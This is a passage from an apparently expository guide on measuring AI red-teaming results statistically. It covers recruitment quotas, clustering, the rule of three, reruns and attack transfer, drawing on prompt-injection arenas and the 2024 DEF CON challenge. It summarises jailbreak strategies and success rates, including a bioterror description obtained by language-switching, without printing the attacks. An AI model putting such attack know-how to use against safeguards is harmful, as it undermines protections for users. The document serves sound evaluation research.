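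Fixing an imbalance during recruitment is usually better than fixing it afterwards. With a *quota*, organisers decide in advance how many people to recruit from each group. If they had collected 1,000 attempts from experts and 1,000 from novices in the earlier example, the weights would have been 0.1 and 1.9 instead of 0.056 and 9.5. The expected reweighted rate would still be 2.4%, but the 2,000 attempts would be about as informative as 1,100 equally weighted ones, instead of 220.

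Quotas have the same weakness as weights, since they balance only the characteristics on the organisers' list. A quota for novices, for example, can be filled by novices who are unusually keen on hacking. Bradley and colleagues note that the statistician Jerzy Neyman made this objection to quotas when he introduced random sampling as an alternative.

Weidinger and colleagues tried to recruit red teamers evenly across gender and ethnicity, and gave each one randomly generated instructions. The instructions specified a rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a demographic group to target. Red teamers chose their own topics within these limits. Random assignment keeps them from all pursuing the easiest goal and allows a fair comparison of success rates between goals.

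Members of the targeted group were meant to carry out half of these attacks, because they might know the relevant stereotypes better. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in success between group members and outsiders, so matching attackers to targets may matter less than matching raters to targets. The study also recruited fewer people than planned from some groups, including non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men, which left fewer conversations about them.

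Detailed assignments require many conversations. Getting reliable results for every combination of, say, five ethnic groups and three genders, at 100 conversations each, would take 1,500 conversations, and adding four age groups would raise this to 6,000. Assignments may also hinder experts who would do better following their own ideas. Ganguli and colleagues kept their instructions open to encourage creativity, and acknowledged that more specific ones might have produced the missing attacks on code. Weidinger and colleagues argue that open instructions did not lead to broader coverage in practice, although the collections they compared also differed in their models, participants and interfaces. An event can use both approaches by assigning goals in some sessions, leaving others free, and reporting the results separately.

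For a claim about ordinary users, organisers could also pay a small random sample of them to attack the model. If the true success rate is 5%, 400 randomly chosen users making one attempt each would usually give an estimate within about two percentage points of it, whereas the estimate from the 2,244 volunteers in the earlier example was off by 4.6 percentage points. Some of the chosen users will decline, which brings back part of the bias, so organisers need to follow up with them and report how many took part. If a larger public event used the same tasks and judge, organisers could also compare its success rate with the sample's to estimate the error from relying on volunteers. Meng suggests using such past errors to judge how large the bias might be in similar studies later.

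## Putting uncertainty on pooled results, including zeros

Recruitment determines which population a success rate describes. The rate's precision depends largely on how many different people produced it. The usual margin-of-error formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Attempts by the same person are rarely independent, because they share that person's skill, habits and favourite tricks.

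In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 50 busiest of the 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time participants discovered templates that worked across many scenarios. Because participants reused these templates, most of the successes that followed add little new information about the models.

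### The design effect

The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering inflates the variance of a rate. If everyone makes m attempts, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Each attempt has m − 1 others by the same person, and each of those adds r to the design effect, the factor that multiplies the variance. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

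Arena participants averaged about 585 attempts each. Dziemian and colleagues don't report r, so any value is an assumption. If r is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 584 × 0.05, or 30.2, and the margin of error is about 5.5 times as wide as the usual formula gives. The 271,588 attempts then provide about as much information as 9,000 independent ones. More attempts by the same 464 people would hardly narrow the margin, because at that r they can never provide more information than 464/0.05, or 9,280, independent attempts.

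With an average success rate of 3.2%, a correlation of 0.05 means that participants' own success rates have a standard deviation of about 3.9 percentage points, which is plausible for a contest open to both novices and experts. In education research, where pupils are clustered in classes, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.311, between AI models' runs on the same problem, although the clusters there are problems, not people.

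The formula also assumes that everyone contributes equally. *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss*, a paper on clinical trials, describes a correction that uses the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. With m as the average number of attempts per person, the corrected formula is

design effect = 1 + (m(1 + CV²) − 1)r

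The CV would be about 2.5 if attempts were spread evenly among the 50 busiest Arena participants and evenly among the other 414. The real CV must be higher because attempts also varied within each group. The table shows how the margin of error around the overall success rate of 3.2% depends on both assumptions.

| Assumed correlation | Equal contributions | 50 people make 88% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
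| 0 | ±0.07 points | ±0.07 points |
| 0.01 | ±0.17 | ±0.43 |
| 0.05 | ±0.36 | ±0.96 |
| 0.20 | ±0.72 | ±1.9 |

With a correlation of 0.05 and unequal contributions, the margin of error is more than 14 times as wide as the usual formula gives, and the 271,588 attempts carry about as much information as 1,300 independent ones.

Dziemian and colleagues report very narrow intervals of 4.68% to 4.96% for tool-using agents, 2.96% to 3.31% for agents that operate a computer screen, and 2.41% to 2.62% for coding agents. These are about as wide as the usual formula gives for independent attempts. Participants divided their attempts among the three settings, so the correction for any one setting is smaller than for the total. But if the margins should be just five times as wide, the interval for computer use would run from about 2.3% to 4.0% and the one for coding from 2.0% to 3.0%. The gap between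 those two could easily be due to a few participants, though tool use would still have a clearly higher rate than coding.

### Measuring the clustering

Researchers who have the full records can measure the effect of clustering instead of assuming a correlation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences. For a success rate, the formula comes to

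standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over participants of (successes − expected successes)²)

Here n is the total number of attempts, and a participant's expected successes are their attempts multiplied by the overall rate. Suppose someone makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds 62 times when the overall rate is 3.2%. That is 30 more successes than the expected 32, so they add 30², or 900, to the sum. 1,000 independent attempts would add only about 31 on average, so this person adds as much uncertainty as about 29,000 independent attempts.

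Miller found that clustering greatly increased standard errors even on ordinary tests with no human attackers. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the usual formula. On MGSM, which has the same maths questions in ten languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question.

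A *bootstrap* by participant is more flexible. The researcher draws 464 participants at random from the original 464, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes all of that participant's attempts. The researcher recalculates the success rate, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling individual attempts would wrongly treat them as independent again. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, but it's useful for statistics that have no convenient formula, such as the share of scenarios with at least one success or a model's place in a ranking.

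Neither method works well when very few people make a large share of the attempts. If one person made a third of them, the result would depend mainly on how often that person happened to be drawn. It also helps to remove each of the busiest participants in turn and see how much the rate changes.

### Models with terms for participants and goals

Attempts can also be clustered by goal, because some goals are easier than others, and participants don't all attack the same goals or models. A *mixed-effects model* separates these influences. A typical one for red-team data is

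log-odds of success = overall level + model + participant + goal

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The participant terms are *random effects*, meaning the method treats them as draws from a bell curve and estimates its width. Goals can have random effects too. The terms for the models being compared are usually *fixed effects*, which the method estimates one by one.

Ganguli and colleagues used such a model to check whether prolific or unusually skilled workers had distorted their 2022 results. They predicted either the worker's rating of the attack or the model judge's harmlessness score. They included a random effect for each worker and fixed effects for the target model's size, its safety measures, the interaction between those two, the harmfulness of the worker's stated plan, and the crowdwork platform. The main results held after these adjustments, and still held when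 they added each outcome as a predictor of the other.

This is reassuring but not surprising, since random assignment kept skilled workers from concentrating on one model. The adjustment also assumes that each worker is equally skilled against every model. Unless the researchers added a term for each worker-model pair, it would miss a worker whose template broke one model hundreds of times and never worked on another. Their appendix gives the conclusion without the coefficients, but anyone can refit the statistical model because the released data identify workers by number.

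In other data, adjustment can reverse a result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI attacker follow 45 versions of red-teaming instructions against five models, producing 20,812 usable attacks. Attacks succeeded slightly more often with long instructions (19.2%) than with short ones (18.0%). But after a mixed-effects model accounted for the target, the type of harm, the source of the instructions and other features, short instructions did significantly better.

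Feffer and colleagues also compared how much each factor mattered. A typical shift between target models changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.31, and a typical shift between types of harm changed them by a factor of 1.24. Both figures are rough because there were only five targets and three types of harm. The attackers were also simulated, and people may respond to instructions differently. Still, the result points to a source of uncertainty that an interval from a single event leaves out. Everyone at an event usually works from the same instructions, and different instructions might have produced a different rate.

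NIST demonstrates mixed-effects models on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. It calls them a promising approach but leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. The mixed-effects models often gave more precise estimates than simple averages, but they require more assumptions. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, but on one set they were more consistent across repeated tries and their scores varied more between questions. For a red-team collection, the same breakdown would show whether organisers should add goals or test each goal more often.

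### Categories with very little data

The Arena had 37 scenarios and 13 models in its main waves, so some scenario-model pairs have few attempts even in a large collection. Suppose a scenario has two successes in 20 attempts on a model that fails 0.5% of the time overall. The observed rate of 10% is too unreliable to use, but replacing it with 0.5% would ignore the two successes.

*Partial pooling*, as in multilevel regression with poststratification, gives an estimate in between. It averages the scenario's own rate, weighted by its number of attempts, with the overall rate, weighted by a constant k. In a simple version, k is (1 − r)/r, where r is now the correlation between attempts on the same scenario. If r is 0.01, k is about 100 and the estimate for this scenario is 2.1%. A scenario with no successes in 325 attempts gets an estimate of 0.12% instead of zero. If both successes in the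 first scenario came from one person, the estimate should be lower still, so the model also needs a term for participants.

Partial pooling is risky when a category is unusual. If a model is safe in every scenario except one, pooling would make that exception look milder than it is. Researchers should therefore report the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

Without pooling, the estimated gap between a category with no successes and any other category can become enormous, because a success rate of zero has log-odds of minus infinity. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) reports a large difference between two kinds of image in attacks on Claude, but treats it as purely descriptive because no attack using one of the two kinds had succeeded.

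### Comparing and ranking models

Thirteen models make 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally safe, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still produce about four "significant" differences on average. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each pair would need a p-value below 0.064%. *Holm's method*, which Feffer and colleagues used, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/78, the next with 5%/77 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

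In the Arena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 1.0% of attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.3%. If each model faced 20,000 independent attempts, which is close to the average, the gap would be 2.8 times its standard error. That exceeds the threshold for a single test (about 2) but not for 78 tests (about 3.4). If 145 people made equal numbers of attempts, and outcomes from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the gap would be only about one standard error. The data therefore don't show which model is safer.

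The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) is far larger. It would still be more than five times its standard error if the correlation were the same and contributions were as uneven as in the Arena overall.

The strategy ranking is even less reliable than the model ranking. Attempts with fake reasoning steps came first at 4.3%, and those telling the agent to stop thinking critically came second at 4.1%. Each figure rests on fewer than 14,000 attempts, so the 0.2-point gap would be smaller than its standard error even if every attempt were independent. With 27 strategies compared, the top one also probably ranked first partly by luck.

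Testing two models on the same attacks can make the comparison more precise, because an easy attack raises both success rates and its effect cancels out of the difference. Miller recommends calculating the difference on each item and then the standard error of those differences. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 and equal standard errors, this halves the variance of the difference. The Arena's fixed set of 2,679 attacks allows paired comparisons, although standard errors should still be clustered by the attack's author. In the open competition, researchers could compare the models that each participant attacked, but the average participant tried only about four. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that handles paired, clustered and multiple comparisons.

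A ranking should also come with its own intervals. Researchers can bootstrap by participant, rank the models in every resample, and report, for example, that a model ranked between third and seventh in 95% of them.

### The rule of three

No attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 of its 37 scenarios. The model faced about 12,000 attempts across all 37, or roughly 325 per scenario. The usual formula for a standard error gives zero when there are no successes, as if the failure rate were known exactly.

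A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be without making such a clean result very unlikely. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

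p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. For 325 attempts the limit is 0.9%, so the data are compatible with any failure rate from zero to almost one in 100. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The rule is common in medicine, where *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. It also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before they interpret a zero. For the Arena, the equivalent check is whether participants overlooked a success and never submitted it, or whether the judge missed one.

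Dependence weakens the rule. Suppose that 13 people made the 325 attempts, with 25 each. The table shows the upper limit under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| All 325 attempts are independent | 0.9% |
| Correlation of 0.05, beta-binomial model | 1.4% |
| Correlation of 0.05, dividing 325 by the design effect | 2.0% |
| Each person's attempts all succeed or all fail | 21% |

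The *beta-binomial model* gives each person their own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends this model over dividing by the design effect, which is a rough approximation when there are no successes. In this example, the approximation gives too high a limit, but both methods give a higher limit than the rule of three.

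### How much evidence a clean result provides

Kaur asks how far a test with no failures should change someone's mind about a model. One measure is the *false certification* rate, the chance that a model with a given harm rate passes with no failures. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 independent trials bring this chance below 5%. This is the rule of three in reverse, since 3/299 is about 1%. For a harm rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 trials. Such a model would have a 59% chance of passing AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

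A clean result also needs an alternative to compare it with. Kaur compares an unsafe model that causes harm at some rate with an acceptable one that causes it half as often. The strength of the evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. For a harm rate of 0.1% and 520 clean trials, this is

(0.999/0.9995)^520 = 0.77

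Kaur expresses likelihood ratios in *bits*, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A ratio of 0.77 is 0.38 bits in favour of the acceptable model. Someone who started at 50% that the model was unsafe would fall only to about 44%. If one of the 520 trials had produced harm, the ratio would be 1.54, or 0.63 bits in the other direction, and the probability would rise to 61%. A single failure is therefore stronger evidence than no failures at this rate, but both are weak evidence.

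| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean trials for under 5% false certification | No failures in 520 trials | One failure in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 3.78 bits towards acceptable | 2.77 bits towards acceptable |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.38 bits towards acceptable | 0.63 bits towards unsafe |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 0.04 bits towards acceptable | 0.96 bits towards unsafe |

In the top row, even a single failure favours the acceptable model, because an unsafe one would have failed about five times. So when Kaur says that zero failures is the stronger evidence at this rate, the comparison is between two results that both favour the acceptable model.

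The required number of trials also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur calculates that a developer then needs 915 clean trials if the unsafe model's harm rate is 1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. These figures assume that the acceptable model's harm rate is exactly half the unsafe model's. A larger gap would make each trial more informative.

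### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

The same calculation works for attacks by skilled people, but it requires both the probability that the attackers succeed against an unsafe model and the probability that they succeed against an acceptable one. Kaur calls the difference between these probabilities *discrimination*.

Suppose an expert team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits towards acceptable. If a second team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure gives only 0.58 bits. Five independent failures by the second team would provide less evidence than one by the first. If the second team succeeds, the ratio is 0.90/0.85, which is almost no evidence.

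A high attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of how useful a red team is for judging safety. Attackers broke all 13 models in the Arena at least once, so a break alone did not distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The models differed in how often attackers succeeded and in how many scenarios.

To measure discrimination, evaluators need to run the same attack procedure on a model they know is unsafe and on one they have good reason to consider acceptable. Kaur notes that developers often build models they know are unsafe but almost never report how well their red teams do against them. An acceptable model is harder to obtain, because evaluators must first establish that it is acceptable.

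### What counts as one trial in a crowd

All these calculations require independent trials, and Kaur warns against counting each message from an adaptive attacker as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person who doesn't know what the first one learned.

Most Arena models were each attacked by 130 to 160 people. Suppose 145 people made 20,000 attempts to break one model and none succeeded. Applied to attempts, the rule of three would put the model's failure rate below 0.015%. Applied to people, it would show only that fewer than about 2% of similar participants could break the model with similar effort. The second claim is much weaker, but it does not require each person's attempts to be independent of one another.

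Even results from different people may not be independent, because people copy attacks. In Tensor Trust, the game in which players attack each other's defences, Chen and colleagues had to separate copying from the tendency of active players to send and receive more attacks. For each attack a player received, they drew up to five others sent to similar players in the previous 24 hours, and compared how often the player later used each kind. Organisers who log what participants have seen can run a similar check. If copying is common, they should treat everyone who used the same source as one cluster.

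Published results rarely include enough detail to make these corrections. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. The failure rate per prompt is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but people outside Anthropic can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outcomes and trials, and none that reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

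## Rerunning transcripts to test whether a failure recurs

Most red-team collections record the outcome of each attack only once. Researchers who still have access to the model can measure how often an attack works through a *rerun*, which means sending the recorded attack to a model again, unchanged or varied. They need new outcomes because a file of successful attacks includes only those that worked when they were recorded, some of them by luck.

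### Why selected successes work less often the second time

Suppose participants send 1,000 different attacks, once each. Unknown to anyone, 900 work 2% of the time and 100 work 60% of the time. About 18 of the weak attacks and 60 of the strong ones succeed, for a total of 78. If researchers resend those 78 to the same model, only about 36 (47%) will work. This is *regression to the mean*. When people select results for being extreme, they partly select for luck, which doesn't carry over to the next try.

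If p is an attack's chance of working on one try, the expected success rate when the successes are rerun is

rerun rate = average of p² / average of p

with both averages taken over all the original attacks. If every attack had the same chance, the rerun rate would equal the original success rate, which is 7.8% in the example. If each attack either always worked or never did, the rerun rate would be 100%. A high rerun rate therefore means that the attacks differ a lot and that most of the successes were not flukes.

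Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that a single selected success can mislead. They sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, and none succeeded in their main test. When they collected 100 responses to each request, half of the requests got at least one response that a model judge counted as a success. A transcript of one such response would look like a transcript of a failure that happens every time.

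The luck can also come from the judge. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) compared counting a jailbreak prompt as successful after one harmful verdict with requiring ten in a row. The stricter rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so it came from inconsistent judging and not from the models. But ten in a row is a harsh standard, since a prompt that gets a harmful verdict 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time. Reporting how many of the ten verdicts were harmful is more informative.

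Fresh reruns remove the selection error as long as researchers leave the original success out of the count. If an attack worked once at the event and then in three of ten reruns, the estimate is 3/10, not 4/11. The error returns if researchers use the reruns to choose the most successful wording. Suppose they try 20 wordings ten times each, and every wording has a 30% chance of working on each try. There is a 62% chance that at least one wording will work six times or more. Researchers who choose that wording need to run it again and count only the new runs before reporting its rate.

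### From one success to a measured rate

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model version, its settings and everything around it, such as hidden instructions, tools and filters.
2. Send the same input repeatedly.
3. Vary the wording and the context while keeping the goal the same.
4. Write down which family of inputs the claim covers, and test new examples from it.
5. Report the failure rate for that family, counting every new example.

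The first step matters because, as Kaur points out, a harm rate depends on more than the model. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's reruns, attacks worked on Kimi K2 35% of the time with its step-by-step reasoning turned off and 30% with it on.

The *temperature* setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got more than one verdict. Even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model repeat itself, verdicts changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, partly because of the judge that gave them. Repeats are therefore still needed at a temperature of zero, and the failure rate measured there may be wrong for users who get the model at a higher temperature.

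Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at a low temperature, and ten when combining several temperatures. These numbers are enough to find the model's usual verdict on a prompt but not to measure a rare failure. If a model fails 5% of the time, ten responses will include no failures 60% of the time.

Rerunning one input also doesn't show how the model responds to other wordings. With a budget of 200 runs, researchers could send 20 wordings ten times each or 200 wordings once each. If outcomes for the same wording have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect for the 20 wordings is 3.7, so their 200 runs are worth about 54 independent ones for estimating the failure rate across the whole family of wordings. Using 200 wordings gives a much better estimate, as long as they aren't edited copies of one another. But only repeats can show whether a few wordings always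 cause the failure or many cause it occasionally, so it makes sense to repeat a subset.

New cases, like the tasks held back in CAISI's hijacking tests, show whether an attack works beyond the examples used to develop it. Researchers can generate them from a rule, such as every combination of ten professions and ten invented laws, and count every result, including the cases where the model behaves properly. They might then report: "The model described an invented law as real in response to 62 of 100 requests to summarise one, each sent once at the default settings."

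### The 2024 DEF CON challenge

The organisers of Generative Red Team 2, the 2024 challenge at DEF CON, asked participants to do much of this testing themselves. In its announcement, AI Village told them that single examples help show where to look, but that a finding needs a representative dataset showing a statistical tendency. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), behind a filter called WildGuard. Participants had to show that OLMo violated its *model card*, the document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. According to the card, for example, the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. Participants could not disprove that with one inappropriate answer, but they could by showing that the model refused only 80% of such questions.

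According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people prepared 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. The judges came mainly from Ai2 and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes. Under AI Village's *Rubric*, they were to grade each report on whether it described a violation of the model card, whether published tests already covered the behaviour, and how good the evidence was. To assess the evidence, they asked how the participant had sampled the data, what changes they had made to it, and how much they had collected. Participants could appeal to independent experts. The software logged every prompt and response, so the judges could check whether someone had reported only the failures.

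The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because a report gave one example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that one example was not enough because a model that behaves properly 99% of the time still fails once in every 100 tries on average.

This frustrated participants used to reporting software bugs, where one working example is usually enough. On the first day, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 bounty for a single valid prompt. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for the smaller bounty, so by the end of the day the organisers had excluded jailbreaks from it. McGregor and colleagues describe a security engineer who started with single jailbreaks and later won two $500 bounties for systematic ones. They believe the engineer would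 have given up without the early $50 payments, and they recommend keeping both tiers but limiting the lower one.

Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, won the prize for best single submission. Shea-Blymyer first got the model to describe a bioterror attack by switching between languages and formats, then looked for a broader flaw in its legal advice. Asking for summaries of laws that didn't exist worked well, because any summary had to be made up. Shea-Blymyer submitted a report with eight such prompts and their success statistics, was asked for 20, and wrote 12 more about other invented documents. Ai2 then added a warning to the model card that the model may accidentally give professional advice.

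Twenty prompts are good evidence that the model invents legal documents when users ask about fictitious ones, but they don't show how often it gives bad answers about real laws. Shea-Blymyer had also chosen this type of request because it got the model to invent documents. The 12 new prompts are therefore a fairer test than the first eight, but only if the count includes any that didn't produce an invented document.

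The event also exposed problems with the standard. While judging, McGregor and colleagues discovered that their setup connecting WildGuard to OLMo was unexpectedly permissive. When the filter detected a harmful request, instead of blocking the answer, it prompted OLMo to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants therefore tested a weaker system than the organisers realised. The judges also found reports whose arguments didn't match their data, and participants had no tool for labelling responses as safe or unsafe. Each report needed something like a small peer review, which would be hard to provide for thousands of submissions.

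AI Village later wrote that the organisers had assumed the tests behind the model card were accurate, but found that faulty tests could give false assurance. At its next event, it asked participants to look for errors in the tests. If the 95% refusal rate came from unusually easy questions, a lower rate on harder ones may show a flaw in the original test rather than a change in the model's behaviour.

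### What transfer between models reveals

An attack *transfers* if it was developed on one model and also works on another. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's reruns are the largest public test of this for agents. Dziemian and colleagues built the fixed set of 2,679 attacks by sampling up to nine successes for each model-scenario pair, and the reruns of each attack included the model it originally worked on.

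Many successful attacks failed when repeated on the model they had first worked on, but at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Only 0.5% of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded, so if every attempt had been equally likely to work, only about 0.5% of the reruns would have succeeded. Most of the successes on Opus therefore came from attacks that were much stronger than average. Each attack was rerun only once, so the results can't show whether half the attacks work every time or all of them work half the time. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that single runs may be unreliable and recommend several.

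Success ranged from 2.5% to 53% depending on the target, but it also depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten.

| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on weaker models |

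Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models often use simpler tricks that better safety training stops. CAISI also considers shared weaknesses a possible explanation. Research on chatbots supports this explanation. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports that transfer depends on how strong an attack is against its source model and on how similarly the source and target models represent text internally. Attacks transferred better after the source model was trained on the target's answers to harmless prompts, so the models seem to share more than gaps in their safety training.

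The pattern in the Arena has other possible explanations. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, which may have been the easiest. If so, attacks from those scenarios would do well on every model. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would help separate this explanation from the original one. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, so some attacks had in effect been tested on several models before the reruns began. Finally, 44 attacks is a small sample, especially if some belong to the same family.

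None of these percentages measures how common successful attacks are, because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts during the competition, but in 45% of the reruns. The rerun rates also depend on the mix of attacks. Suppose a model fails against 60% of the attacks that first worked on robust models and 20% of those that first worked on weak ones. Its overall failure rate would be 24% if a tenth of the set came from robust models, and 40% if half did.

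Including attacks that have already beaten a model also raises the attack success rate measured for it. About 67 attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and at least 22 of them had beaten it before. Dziemian and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Attacks succeeded against it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because none of the attacks had been chosen because they beat it. But at most 369 attacks (nine for each of 41 scenarios) could have been chosen for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of them worked on it again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded against it 36% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

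### Conversations with several turns

The Arena's attacks were easy to repeat because each was a single insertion into a fixed conversation. In a longer chat, what the attacker writes depends on what the model has just said. A recorded third message such as "now do the same for the second person on the list" makes no sense if the model has just refused. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out more generally that a recorded conversation can't specify the right user reply at every turn, because the agent may answer differently on replay.

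Researchers can replay only the user's messages and let the model write its own replies, but this may understate the risk because a real attacker would change course after a refusal. They can also send the whole transcript, including the original model's replies, and test only the final response. This may overstate the risk because the model sees a history in which it has apparently been cooperating.

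In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of replaying conversations, using ordinary requests for help instead of attacks. They had a simulated user talk to different models and selected cases where one model passed and another failed. They then replayed the first model's conversation to the second and counted how often the second model's verdict changed to match the first's.

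| What they replayed | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures |
|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| The other model's whole conversation | 62.5% | 60.4% |

Replaying the user messages from a model's conversations to the same model changed only 3.6% of verdicts. Selecting cases where two models disagreed would cause some regression to the mean, but this probably explains little of the effect because so few verdicts changed on replay.

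Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They built safety tests from attacks on four small models, including multi-turn attacks that carried over those models' replies, and found no evidence of significant bias in the tests. Both findings can be true, because individual verdicts may change in both directions and leave the average about the same. In TurnFlow, the overall pass rate was 35.0% with replayed user messages and 36.5% with a user who reacted to the model. Replays may therefore be good enough for estimating an average over many conversations, but they are weak evidence about whether a model would fail in a particular one.

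To test whether a multi-turn failure recurs, researchers can give new attackers the original goal and tactic and let them respond freely. Each new conversation counts as one trial. A simulated attacker can do this more cheaply, but researchers should check that it keeps to the goal and doesn't stop too early.

### Models that change or disappear

Many models are available only through their developers' servers, and a developer can change the filters or settings or withdraw a version. If an attack that worked during an event fails a month later, the original success may have been a fluke, the developer may have fixed the problem, or a new filter may be blocking the request. Because the Arena tested models without their outer filters, anyone repeating the attacks through the normal service might be testing a different system.

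Once a model version is withdrawn, reruns can measure only its replacement. Organisers can reduce this problem by running the repeats during the event or immediately afterwards and recording the date and exact version. They can also send a fixed set of control prompts with each batch. If the responses to these prompts change sharply between batches, the system has probably changed, and the results shouldn't be pooled.

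Results from later versions of a model are also harder to interpret, because developers may have trained on the reported attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models for this purpose. If an old attack now fails, the developer may have fixed the underlying weakness or only taught the model to recognise that wording, so researchers need to test new variants as well.

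Open models make reruns much easier because anyone can keep a copy. Dreadnode, which hosted the testing platform for the 2024 DEF CON challenge, has published a dataset of about 121,000 rows from the event. The model, OLMo, and the filter, WildGuard, are both open, so researchers can still repeat those attacks if they connect the two in the same permissive way.

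## Finding harms that only show across many outputs

Reruns show how often a model responds badly to one kind of request. To show that the model treats one group worse than another, researchers also need its replies to the same requests with the other group swapped in. Red-team transcripts rarely include those replies.

IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, ran a red-teaming event on cultural bias in November 2024. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) includes an exchange in which a participant asked for two short pitches in favour of making foreign engineers wear Japanese business dress, one for a male co-founder and one for a female co-founder. The model wrote about reputation and competitiveness for the man, and about inclusion and morale for the woman. The participant flagged this as gender bias. But the participant had asked for tailored pitches,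 which call for different arguments, and a model that assigned these two themes at random would match the stereotype half the time.

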